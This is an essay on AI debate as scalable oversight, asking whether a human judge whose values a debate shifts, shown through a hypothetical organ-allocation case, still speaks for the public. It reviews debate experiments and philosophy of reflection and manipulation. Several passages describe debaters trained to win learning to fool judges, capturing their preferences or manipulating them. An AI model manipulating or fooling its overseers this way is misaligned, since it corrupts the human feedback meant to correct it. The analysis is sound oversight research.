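# Whether judges changed by AI debate still speak for the people they represent

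## What AI debate asks of a judge, and whose values her verdict stands for

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more or reason better than the people who oversee them. Two AI systems argue over a question, a human judge decides which of them won, and developers use her verdict to train the systems. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They reasoned that a person who cannot find or check an answer alone may still be able to tell when one debater has exposed a flaw in the other's case. The method is part of scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research concerned with keeping human supervision useful as AI systems become more capable than their supervisors.

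Debate works by changing the judge's mind, which is what it is meant to do on a question of fact. But when the judge is deciding what matters and how much, the arguments may also change what she cares about. Her verdict may then no longer express the values of the people she represents.

In a hypothetical case, a health service wants an AI system to help allocate scarce donor organs and must decide whether younger patients should come first. Two AI systems debate the question in front of one judge. Before the debate, she rates her support for giving younger patients priority at 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. Afterwards, she rates it at 7 and awards the win to the debater who argued for it. Among the public the health service answers to, 40% favour giving younger patients priority.

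### How a debate runs

The simplest version in the 2018 paper has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. (They are free to choose, and may choose the same one.)
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The winner collects the reward at the loser's expense, so each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning.

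The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, for instance to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues openly present as an empirical assumption.

"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the process with a choice of holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The debate shouldn't stop just because the judge feels certain, since she may have felt certain about Bali before she remembered the passport. The design therefore relies on her changing her mind along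 the way, though she should settle by the end. The paper suggests checking this by asking her opinion after different statements.

In this example, the debate changes only what the traveller knows. Her taste in weather stays the same, and in a later version of the debate one side relies on it, answering a complaint about Bali's heat by reminding her that she prefers too hot to too cold. In the organ debate, the corresponding preference is itself in dispute.

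The theory behind debate also leaves the judge's values out of the picture. Irving and colleagues replace her with a function $H$, an algorithm of limited power whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of its input and which outputs 1 or 0. Suppose that Alice makes one statement $x$ to get a yes on question $q$, and Bob makes one reply $y$ to get a no. With best play Alice wins exactly when

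$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\, H(q,x,y)=1,$$

that is, when she has an opening that survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds a quantifier. With polynomially many turns, best play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. $H$ on its own reaches only the class P, which theorists believe to be far smaller.

The authors offer this only as an analogy. For questions of value, it leaves out any comparison between the standard the judge would have applied at the start and the one she applies at the end. $H$ takes the whole transcript as input, so a judge whom the transcript sways still counts as a function of this kind. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a later restatement of the theory, models the human as an oracle that maps each question to a probability distribution over answers, and calls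 for procedures that stay safe even when she errs systematically. But she can err only if there is an answer she ought to have given, and on the organ question people disagree about what that answer is.

### From verdicts to training

Developers turn verdicts into behaviour through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever was rewarded. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes one method. One copy of a Google model solves a mathematics problem, another copy argues against the solution, and a weaker model judges the exchange eight times. The solver's reward is its share of the votes, $r$, and the critic's is $1-r$, so six votes out of eight give the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% for a baseline without a critic. More importantly, the solver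 was much slower to learn how to fool the judge.

Kenton and colleagues kept their judge model fixed throughout training, but nobody can do that with a person. Eight votes reduce the random variation in a judge's verdicts, but they would not correct a shift that the debate produces in every judge who reads it.

Because human judges' time is expensive, Irving and colleagues proposed training a second model to predict their verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. The verdicts of fairly few people would then shape a very large number of rewards. Because a judge gives her verdict at the end of a debate, the predictor would learn only from the changed judge, with the beliefs and values she has by then, and never from the original judge. After training, the developers can skip the debate and have the system state only its answer. A surgeon who consulted the organ system would read "younger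 patients first" without seeing the debate or learning about the woman who went from 3 to 7.

Changes in a judge may also accumulate over many debates. In Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, each participant judged only one debate, so that one debate could not influence the next. Training on human verdicts probably couldn't keep to that limit. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) did not rule out thousands or even tens of thousands of people answering questions and judging debates millions or perhaps tens of millions of times, which is roughly a thousand short sessions per person. After that many sessions, a judge's judgment may differ greatly from what it was at the start. It is still unclear how far a shift from one debate carries over to other questions. When Carro and colleagues tested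 judges on a different question within the same topic, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

### The values a verdict should capture

The researchers who developed debate had a target in mind that the health service would not necessarily have reached by just using the 3. Irving and Askell define human values, roughly, as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection", with differences between groups taken into account. They distrust first answers because people have biases, lack relevant knowledge and can only think so hard for so long. Answers can also depend on how a question is worded. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), the post announcing the paper, gives the example that including the word "morally" can change how wrong people judge an act to be.

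Irving and Askell instead want to align AI with the answer a person would give if someone pointed out her biases in a way that helped her avoid them, gave her access to all the knowledge in the world, and let her think for as long as she liked. Philosophers call this state reflective equilibrium, and Irving and Askell treat debate as one practical attempt to approximate it.

On this definition, the 3 has no special standing. Perhaps the judge had never considered how many years of life a transplant gives to patients of different ages, and would have said 7 all along if she had. But much depends on what "suitably" means. An argument could move her four points up the scale by removing a bias or by instilling a new preference, and the definition has no rule for telling these apart.

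Irving and Askell themselves think it unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for actual people, and they cite Robert Sugden's objection to picturing a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell. If people have no finished set of values beneath their errors, a debate partly creates the judge's answer instead of simply uncovering it. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) supports this doubt by documenting instability in people's responses about who should get a kidney, and it warns that AI tools built on such responses may not match what the people concerned value. Some of the gap between 3 and 7 might have appeared without any debate.

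### A judge who can move and a judge who cannot

Debate does nothing for a judge whom no argument can shift, because she reaches the verdict she would have reached without it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) states that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as one. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people might believe whatever they want to hear, and left open whether debate could talk anyone out of a mistaken moral sentiment.

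Training debaters against a judge who never changes her mind could well make things worse, since the easiest way to win is to agree with her. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports an experiment in which models debated subjective questions before a judge with a described persona, in one case a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. When the models could choose a side, they tended to pick the one that suited the persona over the one that matched their own prior view.

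So the judge has to be open to persuasion, and the best recent evidence suggests that people are. Carro and colleagues recorded which of two statements about an unfamiliar technology each participant believed, showed them a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and asked them again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When participants instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The gain from debate came entirely from people changing their minds, and the experimenters could call it a gain because they knew which statement was true.

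The organ question has no answer key. A judge who moves from 3 to 7 may have corrected herself or may have come to want something else, and in the second case her verdict may stand for nobody but the person she has just become. That is the dilemma: without the capacity to move she is useless to debate, and with it she may stop being the person whose view anyone asked for. (Designers have safeguards against debaters who manipulate her, such as keeping statements short, but honest arguments can change values too.)

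One response is to exclude value judgements from debate. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) do this in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which outlines how a developer might show that a debate-trained research system is safe. They restrict the system to technical questions about AI research and assume that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it doesn't solve the problem, because others want to use debate for value judgements. Kenton and colleagues list "navigating subjective value judgments and tradeoffs" among the tasks where such oversight is most needed, though they tested only mathematics.

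### Two links between the verdict and the public

The judge in the organ case is a proxy for the public. The health service takes her verdict to stand for what the public values, which works only if two separate links hold.

One runs from the original judge to the changed judge. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study it in a setting with one person and one AI assistant. Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, finds it easier to soothe her worries about health, and she ends up eating badly and content. The Alice at the end approves. The Alice at the start would have been horrified. Write $\theta_0$ for her state of mind at the start, $\theta_H$ for her state at the end, and $R_\theta$ for how she scores events when in state $\theta$.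 A designer can then train the assistant to maximise either

$$\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \quad\text{or}\quad \sum_t R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$ and $a_t$ the assistant's action. Debate resembles the second sum, since the verdict comes from the judge as she is at the end. Carroll and colleagues warn that this choice gives an AI system a free hand to influence her, because her earlier evaluations count for nothing. The first sum has a different defect: it can lock a person into views she would have outgrown for good reasons. They compare eight such objectives and find that each one either invites undesirable influence or is too cautious to be of much use.

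The other link runs from the judge to other people, and it can fail while the first holds. A judge whom the debate left exactly as she was could still hold views that hardly anyone shares. The reverse also happens. Had she started at 7 and dropped to 3, she would have changed just as much and ended up closer to the majority. As things stand she has gone from the side of the 60% who do not favour the rule to the side of the 40% who do. (The two figures measure different things. A score of 4 would not have made her a faithful copy of a public that is 40% in favour, since one is the strength of a single person's support and the other a count of people.)

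Irving and Askell mostly set this link aside because aligning an AI system with one person is already hard enough, but they say that individuals and cultures will still disagree even at reflective equilibrium. So even a perfectly corrected judge could have no claim to speak for her neighbours. When a question depends on such disagreement, they recommend either acting in a way that is reasonable whoever is right or waiting and deliberating further. That advice is poorly suited to organ allocation, because a donated kidney can't be stored for long and has to go to someone.

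*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) describes an algorithm that matches kidney donors with patients using moral judgments collected from online workers. The researchers advised against using the resulting weights in practice, because the workers might not represent the general population and because whoever makes such judgments should have access to expert advice, for example on the prognosis of a patient whose skin cancer is in remission. Both concerns are sensible, but expert advice can make a panel less representative, because its members then know things the public does not. The same gap arises in deliberative polls, which survey a random sample of citizens before and after balanced briefing and discussion.

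The public also doesn't hold one simple view that a judge could bring to a debate. In the interviews reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), ten participants wanted kidneys to go to the patients who would gain most, and considered age and life expectancy for that reason. Seven participants, including four of those ten, gave weight to how many other people would benefit. A debate can change the verdict of people like these just by shifting how much weight they give to values they already hold.

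There are four competing answers to what the health service should do with its 7. The first is that only the judge's original values count, so her verdict has authority only where it follows from what she cared about before the debate. The second is that her better-informed values count, meaning those she would hold if she knew more and reasoned well, whether or not they match her original ones. The third is that the process of change matters, so the 7 stands if she reached it in the right way. The fourth is that the people she represents must ratify the change, however well she reached her new view, because the rule is theirs and 60% of them do not yet support it.

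## Separating what the judge learned from what she came to value

The judge's move from 3 to 7 could have come about in several ways, and some of them leave her better placed to speak for the public than others. At least four things might have happened to her during the debate:

- She learned a fact. She had assumed that a transplant adds about as many years to an old patient's life as to a young one's, and one debater produced survival figures that contradict this.
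- She saw a new implication of a value she already held. She has always cared about fairness and took it to mean first come, first served. An argument convinced her that it's also unfair when some people get far fewer years of life than others.
- She gave an old value a new weight. Life-years and fairness both mattered to her all along, but life-years now count for more when the two conflict.
- She took on a new value. It had never occurred to her that what society has spent on educating a young adult could be a reason to save that person, and now she thinks it is.

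Strictly speaking, the judge's values change when she gives an old value a new weight or takes on a new value. Learning a fact doesn't change her values, and seeing a new implication is a borderline case. She may be unable to tell which of these has happened, since each can feel like realising that younger patients should go first.

Medical ethics has a close parallel in substituted judgement, the standard that a relative deciding for an unconscious patient should choose what the patient would have chosen. Suppose a patient always refused a certain drug because it made him drowsy, and a doctor tells his sister about a new version without that side effect. She can accept it on his behalf even though he never heard of it. But if the doctor persuades her that her brother cares too much about staying alert, and she accepts the old drug for that reason, she is no longer deciding as he would.

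The organ judge who learns the survival figures is like the sister who learns about the new drug. Her revised score is roughly what people with her original values would give if they had the same figures. The public doesn't have the figures, and the figures may be wrong, so learning new facts also carries some risk that she will represent the public less well. But anyone can check the figures without first agreeing about what matters.

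A new implication of a value is harder to check. Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), imagines a father who tells his children not to treat others unfairly. He has some examples in mind but would deny that he meant only those. If a child later convinces him that some other act is unfair too, he can say that his instruction covered it from the start. A judge who concludes that fairness demands more than she had thought can make a similar claim about the public's commitment to fairness. Her claim is weaker than the one she can make about survival figures, because people who agree that fairness matters may disagree about what it demands.

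The judge can't make that claim when she reweights her values. The health service wanted to learn from her, as a proxy, how much fairness should give way to life-years, and her new answer may be hers alone. It may also be a better answer, which is why people dispute whether such changes are legitimate. If she adopts a new value, she moves even further from the people she represents, since they may never have considered it.

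### Dividing the four points

Suppose that the judge's support for the younger-first rule is a weighted sum of two considerations:

$$\text{support}=w_1\times\text{life-years}+w_2\times\text{fairness}.$$

The judge scores how well the rule serves each consideration on a scale from 0 to 10, and her weights for the considerations add up to 1. Before the debate, she gives life-years a weight of 0.4 and fairness 0.6, and she scores the rule 4.5 on life-years and 2 on fairness. Her support is $0.4\times4.5+0.6\times2=3$. Afterwards, her weights are 0.8 and 0.2, her scores are 8 and 3, and her support is $0.8\times8+0.2\times3=7$.

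Two further combinations never occurred but are easy to work out. In the table, "beliefs" means the two scores.

| | Old weights (0.4 and 0.6) | New weights (0.8 and 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Old beliefs (4.5 and 2) | 3 | 4 |
| New beliefs (8 and 3) | 5 | 7 |

If the beliefs change first, they take her from 3 to 5 and the weights then take her from 5 to 7, so each accounts for 2 points. If the weights change first, they account for 1 point and the beliefs for 3. Both changed during the same debate, so there is no reason to prefer one order. Averaging the two orders assigns 2.5 points to beliefs and 1.5 to weights. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. Labour economists face the same ambiguity when they use the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition to split a wage gap into a part due to differences in workers' qualifications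 and a part due to differences in how employers reward those qualifications.

The order matters because the two changes interact. New beliefs alone add 2 points to her support and new weights alone add 1, but together they add 4, one more than the sum. Under her original beliefs, the rule's scores on fairness and life-years were 2.5 apart, so moving 0.4 of the weight from fairness to life-years added $0.4\times2.5=1$. With her new beliefs, the scores were 5 apart, so the same shift added 2. Averaging the two orders splits the extra point equally, but this is a convention, and critics of the debate could attribute the whole point to the weights while defenders attribute it to belief.

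The split is also a poor guide to what decided the verdict. Suppose she awards the win to the younger-first debater only if her support is above 5. New weights alone would have left her at 4, and new beliefs alone at exactly 5, which is undecided. So although belief accounts for most of the movement, the debater would not have won without the change in weights. A health service that wanted to combine the original judge's values with the changed judge's information would record a 5.

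The belief share includes both facts and implications. The life-years score rose because she learned survival figures, and the fairness score rose because she changed her mind about what fairness requires. With the old weights, the rise in the life-years score contributes $0.4\times3.5=1.4$ points and the rise in the fairness score contributes $0.6\times1=0.6$. With the new weights, they contribute 2.8 and 0.2. Averaging across the two sets of weights gives 2.1 points for the new facts and 0.4 for the new view of fairness, which add up to the belief share of 2.5.

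### What a researcher would have to ask

To do this with a real judge, a researcher needs her scores and weights from before and after the debate, on scales whose meaning doesn't change. Doubling every score and halving every weight leaves her support unchanged, so the researcher has to define what a 0 and a 10 stand for, for example in years of life gained. The method also assumes that her support is a weighted sum, but some people follow rules that no weighted sum can express, such as never counting age unless two patients are otherwise equal.

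One way to find the weights is to infer them from choices. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, did this for kidney allocation by showing people pairs of hypothetical patients described by eight features, including the years of life each would gain, the years each had waited and the number of children each supported. They modelled the choice between patients A and B as

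$$\ln\frac{P(\text{choose }A)}{P(\text{choose }B)}=\sum_F \beta_F\,(A_F-B_F),$$

where $A_F$ and $B_F$ are the patients' values on feature $F$ and $\beta_F$ is the weight that the person gives it. Because the description states how many years each patient would gain, the person's own beliefs about transplant medicine shouldn't affect her choice. A researcher could run the task before and after a debate to see whether the weights had moved, and ask separately how many years she thinks young and old patients typically gain. Age was not among the eight features, so an organ study would have to add it.

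If a debate makes someone more consistent without changing her priorities, all of her estimated weights $\beta_F$ will grow in proportion, so the researcher has to compare the ratios between them. In the example, the weight on life-years rises from two thirds of the weight on fairness to four times it.

It would also help to ask the judge about the two combinations that never occurred. Before the debate, the researcher could tell her to suppose that younger patients gain far more years and then ask for her level of support. Her answer should be near 5 if she can apply her present weights to facts she doesn't yet believe and if the researcher can guess which facts will come up. The 4 is harder to get because she would have to set aside what she has learned, and people are bad at recalling how things looked to them before they knew an answer. A comparison group that received the facts without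 the arguments would be a useful check.

### Whether facts and values come apart

Some philosophers would object that the exercise assumes a boundary between facts and values that doesn't exist. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), Hilary Putnam pointed to words such as "cruel", which philosophers call thick concepts because they describe and evaluate at once. Nobody can use the descriptive part properly without some grasp of the evaluation. If a debater calls it a waste to give a kidney to a man of 78, the word "waste" conveys both a prognosis and a criticism, and a judge who comes to accept it has changed her mind about both. Even the life-years score contains a value judgement if she counts a year of good health for more than a year of illness.

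Changes in belief and changes in values can also influence each other. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, which had opposite results on whether it deters murder. Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing. If the organ judge first warmed to younger patients and then accepted the survival figures because they suited her, the decomposition would still count those figures under belief, because it measures how much each change added to her score and not what caused the change.

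Putnam objected to a dichotomy between facts and values, a division that sorts every statement into one of two classes with nothing in common. He accepted that distinguishing facts from values can be useful for particular purposes, and a rough distinction will often be enough for the health service. It can treat a claim as factual if someone with the opposite priorities would accept it on the same evidence. An advocate of strict waiting order could accept the survival figures, but she would probably reject the word "waste". When this test gives no clear result, the health service can report a range for how much of the judge's change was learning. On the strictest reading, only the 2.1 points from new facts count as learning, and the other 1.9 must be justified in some other way.

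### When the judge could have predicted her own shift

A person who is about to hear new evidence usually can't say which way it will move her. Bas van Fraassen turned a version of this thought into a requirement of rationality in *Belief and the Will* (1984). Write $P_0(A)$ for a person's present credence in a claim $A$, meaning her degree of confidence between 0 and 1, and $P_1(A)$ for her credence at some later time. His reflection principle is

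$$P_0\big(A\mid P_1(A)=r\big)=r.$$

On the supposition that she will be 70% confident of something tomorrow, she should be 70% confident of it now. Weighting each possible future credence by how likely she thinks it is gives

$$P_0(A)=\sum_r r\,P_0\big(P_1(A)=r\big)=\mathbb{E}_0\big[P_1(A)\big],$$

so her present credence should equal the credence she expects to have.

Suppose the judge is 40% confident that younger recipients gain at least twice as many years as older ones. She thinks the debate is equally likely to raise this to 70% or lower it to 10%. The average is 40%, so she satisfies the rule even though she is sure to change her mind. Now suppose she expects to finish at 70% whatever the facts are. If she thinks good evidence will take her there, she already has reason to be at 70%. If she stays at 40%, she must expect something other than evidence to move her, which is why a predictable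 shift suggests steering.

Carro and colleagues, for example, had both debaters write at the same time because earlier work had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second. A judge who knew about that tendency and the speaking order could predict, before reading the debate, which way she would lean.

A predictable average shift across many judges doesn't necessarily break the rule, which applies to what a judge can foresee from her own position. If a claim is true and the evidence for it is good, a fair debate will move most judges towards it, and someone who already knows the answer can predict this. A judge can also obey the rule and still have been steered, because a debater who shows her only the convenient facts may move her in a direction she couldn't have expected.

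Van Fraassen supported the principle with a betting argument. If someone violates it, a bookmaker who knows no more than she does can offer her a series of bets, some now and some later, that each look fair to her at the time but together guarantee that she loses money. David Christensen replied in *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991) that a bookmaker can also make a sure profit by betting with each member of a married couple who disagree, yet nobody concludes that spouses must share all their opinions. He also described someone who is about to take a drug that will make her confident that she can fly. She can foresee that confidence, but the rational response is to distrust her later self rather than become confident now.

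Frank Arntzenius showed in *Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection* (2003) that the principle can fail even when a person reasons well throughout. In his example, a traveller will reach Shangri-La by the mountains if a fair coin lands heads and by the sea if it lands tails. If she goes by sea, the guardians will replace her memories of the voyage with false memories of mountains when she arrives. While she walks through the mountains, she is certain the coin landed heads, but she knows that on arrival she will be only 50% confident, because she would remember mountains either way. She makes no mistake at either point, but she loses information. A judge who can't remember by the end of a long debate which claims the other side refuted has a milder form of the same problem.

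Rachael Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection* (2009), worked out when the principle holds. Roughly, it applies to someone who knows her current credences and is certain that she will update on true evidence in the standard Bayesian way. If she expects to fall short of that, she should correct for the expected distortion, as she would for a thermometer that reads two degrees high. Few judges could be certain of updating so well after an hour with two skilled debaters, so a foreseeable shift is a reason to examine the procedure and doesn't show that they are irrational.

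All of this concerns beliefs, and it doesn't carry over easily to values. A judge should defer to her later credence because it is a better-informed estimate of whether something is true. If there is a fact about how much fairness matters, her weight of 0.6 could be an estimate of that fact, and if she expected to end at 0.2, she should already have lowered it. But if her weights express what she cares about, they aren't estimates, and she can expect them to change without being mistaken now. For example, a woman expecting her first child may be fairly sure that she will soon care less about her career, but that gives her no reason to care less about it today.

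So the health service can apply van Fraassen's rule to the judge's belief about survival, but it cannot simply apply it to her weights. A predictable change in weights is still worth knowing about, because it can show what is causing the change. If judges reliably end up favouring life-years when the more fluent debater argues for them, and fairness when that debater switches sides, then fluency is changing their weights, which hardly anyone would call legitimate.

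### Experiments on questions with known answers

The main experiments on human judges concern belief. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. These judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds, and the judge could question either. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random.

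Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 sessions with a single adviser, a format called consultancy. The later conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also had human judges assess claims about climate change, and debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points across the two topics.

On COVID-19, debate raised the sceptics' accuracy from 62.0% to 69.0%, almost exactly as much as it raised the mainstream group's (64.2% to 71.1%). With a single adviser, the sceptics also improved, from 59.3% to 64.3%, but the mainstream group got worse, dropping from 63.4% to about 56%. Debate's lead over the single adviser was therefore smaller among sceptics (4.7 points, not statistically significant) than in the mainstream group (15.2 points).

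The sessions with a single adviser also contain the kind of predictable shift that van Fraassen's rule identifies. When the adviser argued against a judge's first answer, about 60% of judges switched to its side. When it agreed with them, only about 14% changed their answer. The adviser's side was assigned at random, so it was no evidence about the claim, yet anyone who knew it could have made a good guess at the judge's final answer. Among judges who began with the right answer and met an adviser arguing for the wrong one, just over half ended up wrong.

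Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 views of their human judges and had it judge as well. These AI judges reached up to 78.5% accuracy in debates, well above the humans. But they agreed with the person they were imitating only 66.1% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o did without any personal details (67.9%). The extra accuracy is welcome on a question of fact, but a stand-in that disagrees with its person about a third of the time would be a poor proxy on the organ question.

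The October 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues used less familiar topics, such as mirror-image molecules and nuclear fusion, on which people have weaker opinions. Its 507 participants were split across five conditions, and the 16-point rise in accuracy after a debate comes from only 92 of them. About 21% of those judges switched from the false statement to the true one, and about 4% switched the other way. A rise in confidence doesn't show that judges learned anything. With a single adviser, nearly equal numbers switched each way, yet average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, more than it did after a debate.

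There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the size of the gain. The debate group started ten points below the group with a single adviser, so the two were closer at the end (57.6% against 48.8%) than their gains suggest. Judges who started with a mistaken general view of the topic improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most of them were still wrong.

The evidence that corrections carry over to related questions is weaker. The confidence interval for accuracy on those questions runs from 49% to 67%, so the judges may have done no better than guessing. A similar test could help separate beliefs from weights. What a judge learns about kidney survival should change her views only where kidney survival is relevant. If she has come to care more about life-years in general, her answers about ventilators and vaccines should shift too.

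Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, might limit all of these corrections. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested 192 people on hard questions in law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The participants knew that the AI model they consulted was usually but not always right. Half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. After participants talked with the model, the odds they gave to its preferred answer roughly tripled in this group and rose about fivefold in the other.

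Seeing both sides thus reduced the model's influence and helped people on the questions the model got wrong, but it did not significantly improve accuracy overall. Recchia and colleagues measured 73% accuracy with the paired arguments and 69% without, while the model alone reached 75%. Confidence was also less accurate among people who had read both arguments, the reverse of what Rahman and colleagues found. A pair of arguments at the start is a much more limited procedure than a debate with rebuttals, which may explain part of the difference.

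Judges can also change their minds for reasons unrelated to the arguments. Carro and colleagues had panels of AI judges discuss a debate after reading it. When all three members were copies of the same model, a lone judge with an accurate general view of the topic gave up the right answer in 25.8% of cases, while a lone judge with a mistaken general view switched to the right answer in only 17.7%. In panels of seven identical models, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The judges who started with the accurate view were also more confident, so a lack of confidence doesn't explain why they gave way. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, clearly with seven members and less certainly with three. Human panels showed no similar pattern, and their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before discussion to 62.2% after.

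All of these studies used questions with known answers, so the improvements they report are corrections of belief. None shows a judge changing her values legitimately. Carro and colleagues chose factual questions because a debate on a subjective question could show whether judges changed their minds, but not necessarily whether their judgement had improved. If the organ judge's life-years score rose because she learned accurate survival figures, these results suggest that debate is reasonably good at producing that sort of change. They don't support the move from 0.4 to 0.8.

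### How much people change without a debate

Some of the change in the judge's views may have nothing to do with the debaters. The best available baseline comes from the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, in which nobody tried to persuade the participants. They analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. In each session, participants made 60 choices between two patients. Six of these choices came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them.

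People departed from their usual answer in 6% to 20% of repeats on average, depending on the choice. Their answers varied more when the features favoured different patients than when nearly all favoured the same one. They also varied more when the person's own estimated weights made the choice close. This is a problem for the organ question, because one would expect a judge who starts at 3 out of 10 with two conflicting values to vary in her answer.

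The weights also drifted. Keswani and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately for each session and found that the weights differed more when the sessions were further apart, although the correlation was weak ($\rho=-0.12$). Models trained on a person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the people whose answers and weights were least stable than for the most stable group. About 1,400 people took part, but the analysis covers only those who kept coming back and passed the attention checks, so the true drift may be larger.

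We can know that someone's weights have moved without knowing why. Many participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or they may have worked out what they cared about. Their choices would look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

These percentages show that one rating before the debate and one after are not enough. If the judge had rated the rule twice in the week before the debate and given it a 3 and then a 5, there would be much less reason to attribute her 7 afterward to the debaters than if she had given it a 3 both times. The percentages can't be subtracted from her four-point rise, though, because they count reversed choices and her ratings measure strength of support.

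## Persuasion and manipulation when debaters are trained to win

Even if the debaters caused all of the judge's rise from 3 to 7, they may have done so in an unacceptable way. Their training is a reason to worry, because a debater gets the same reward for a win no matter how it persuaded the judge.

In the organ example, a debater trained to win would be tempted to work on the judge's weights rather than her scores. With her new scores for the rule (8 on life-years and 3 on fairness) and her old weights (0.4 and 0.6), the judge's support was exactly 5, just short of what the younger-first debater needed. Raising her life-years score by another point would add 0.4, while moving a tenth of the total weight from fairness to life-years would add $0.1\times(8-3)=0.5$. The debater also can't raise the life-years score very far, because the opponent can use the survival records to show that it is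 exaggerated. No records show how much fairness ought to count, so the debater can keep pushing on the weights for as long as the judge keeps changing them.

If that is how she got from 0.4 to 0.8, she has undergone preference capture, meaning that her preferences changed because the change served the persuader's objective, whether or not good reasons supported it. A rough test is whether the same debater, if rewarded for defending strict waiting order, would have lowered her weight on life-years to 0.2. If so, its objective explains where she ended up. A captured preference can still be a good one, just as a doctor who prescribes a drug for the commission may happen to pick the right drug. But the patient can't infer from his choice that the drug suits her, and the health service can't treat a captured verdict as evidence of what the judge, or anyone she represents, would value on reflection.

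Capture and manipulation can each occur without the other. A debater that tricks the judge about survival rates manipulates her without changing her preferences. A debater can also capture a preference by methods that many philosophers wouldn't call manipulative, since they disagree about what manipulation is.

### When persuasion becomes manipulation

Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) sorts most definitions of manipulation into three families, which treat it as bypassing reason, as a kind of trickery, or as a kind of pressure.

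The strictest version of the first view defines manipulation as changing what someone does without any input from their deliberation, which is how people (probably wrongly) imagine subliminal advertising works. A debater that can only send text to someone who is weighing arguments would hardly ever manipulate in this sense. A looser version counts every non-rational influence as manipulation, which is far too broad because it includes dressing up for a job interview.

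Framing is a harder case because a debater has to word its claims somehow. Patients, for example, are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die. Noggle argues that being unable to avoid influencing people doesn't excuse manipulating them on purpose. A passenger on a packed subway train can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door. A debater trained on judges' verdicts would settle on whichever wording won.

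Noggle's own early account belongs to the trickery family. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), he proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals, and that a manipulator tries to make another person's states fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also fall short, when someone dwells on something that matters little to her choice. Suppose the younger-first debater describes at length a 19-year-old patient who plays the violin. Every detail is true, but the judge soon thinks of little else. On this account, the debater may have manipulated her through her attention.

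It is difficult to decide whose ideals to use. Noggle used the influencer's own, so a manipulator is someone who tries to induce a state he himself regards as faulty. But a model trained on verdicts may have no view about how much sympathy a young patient deserves, and then there is no standard to apply. Other philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, prefer an objective standard, but applying one requires knowing how much weight youth should have, which is what the debate was about. Noggle's account therefore works well when a debater misleads the judge about survival, but poorly when it changes how much weight she gives to each consideration.

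Pressure, such as nagging or guilt-tripping, is less of a concern in AI debate because a debater can't sulk or withdraw its friendship. It could still tell the judge that decent people would be ashamed to vote the other way.

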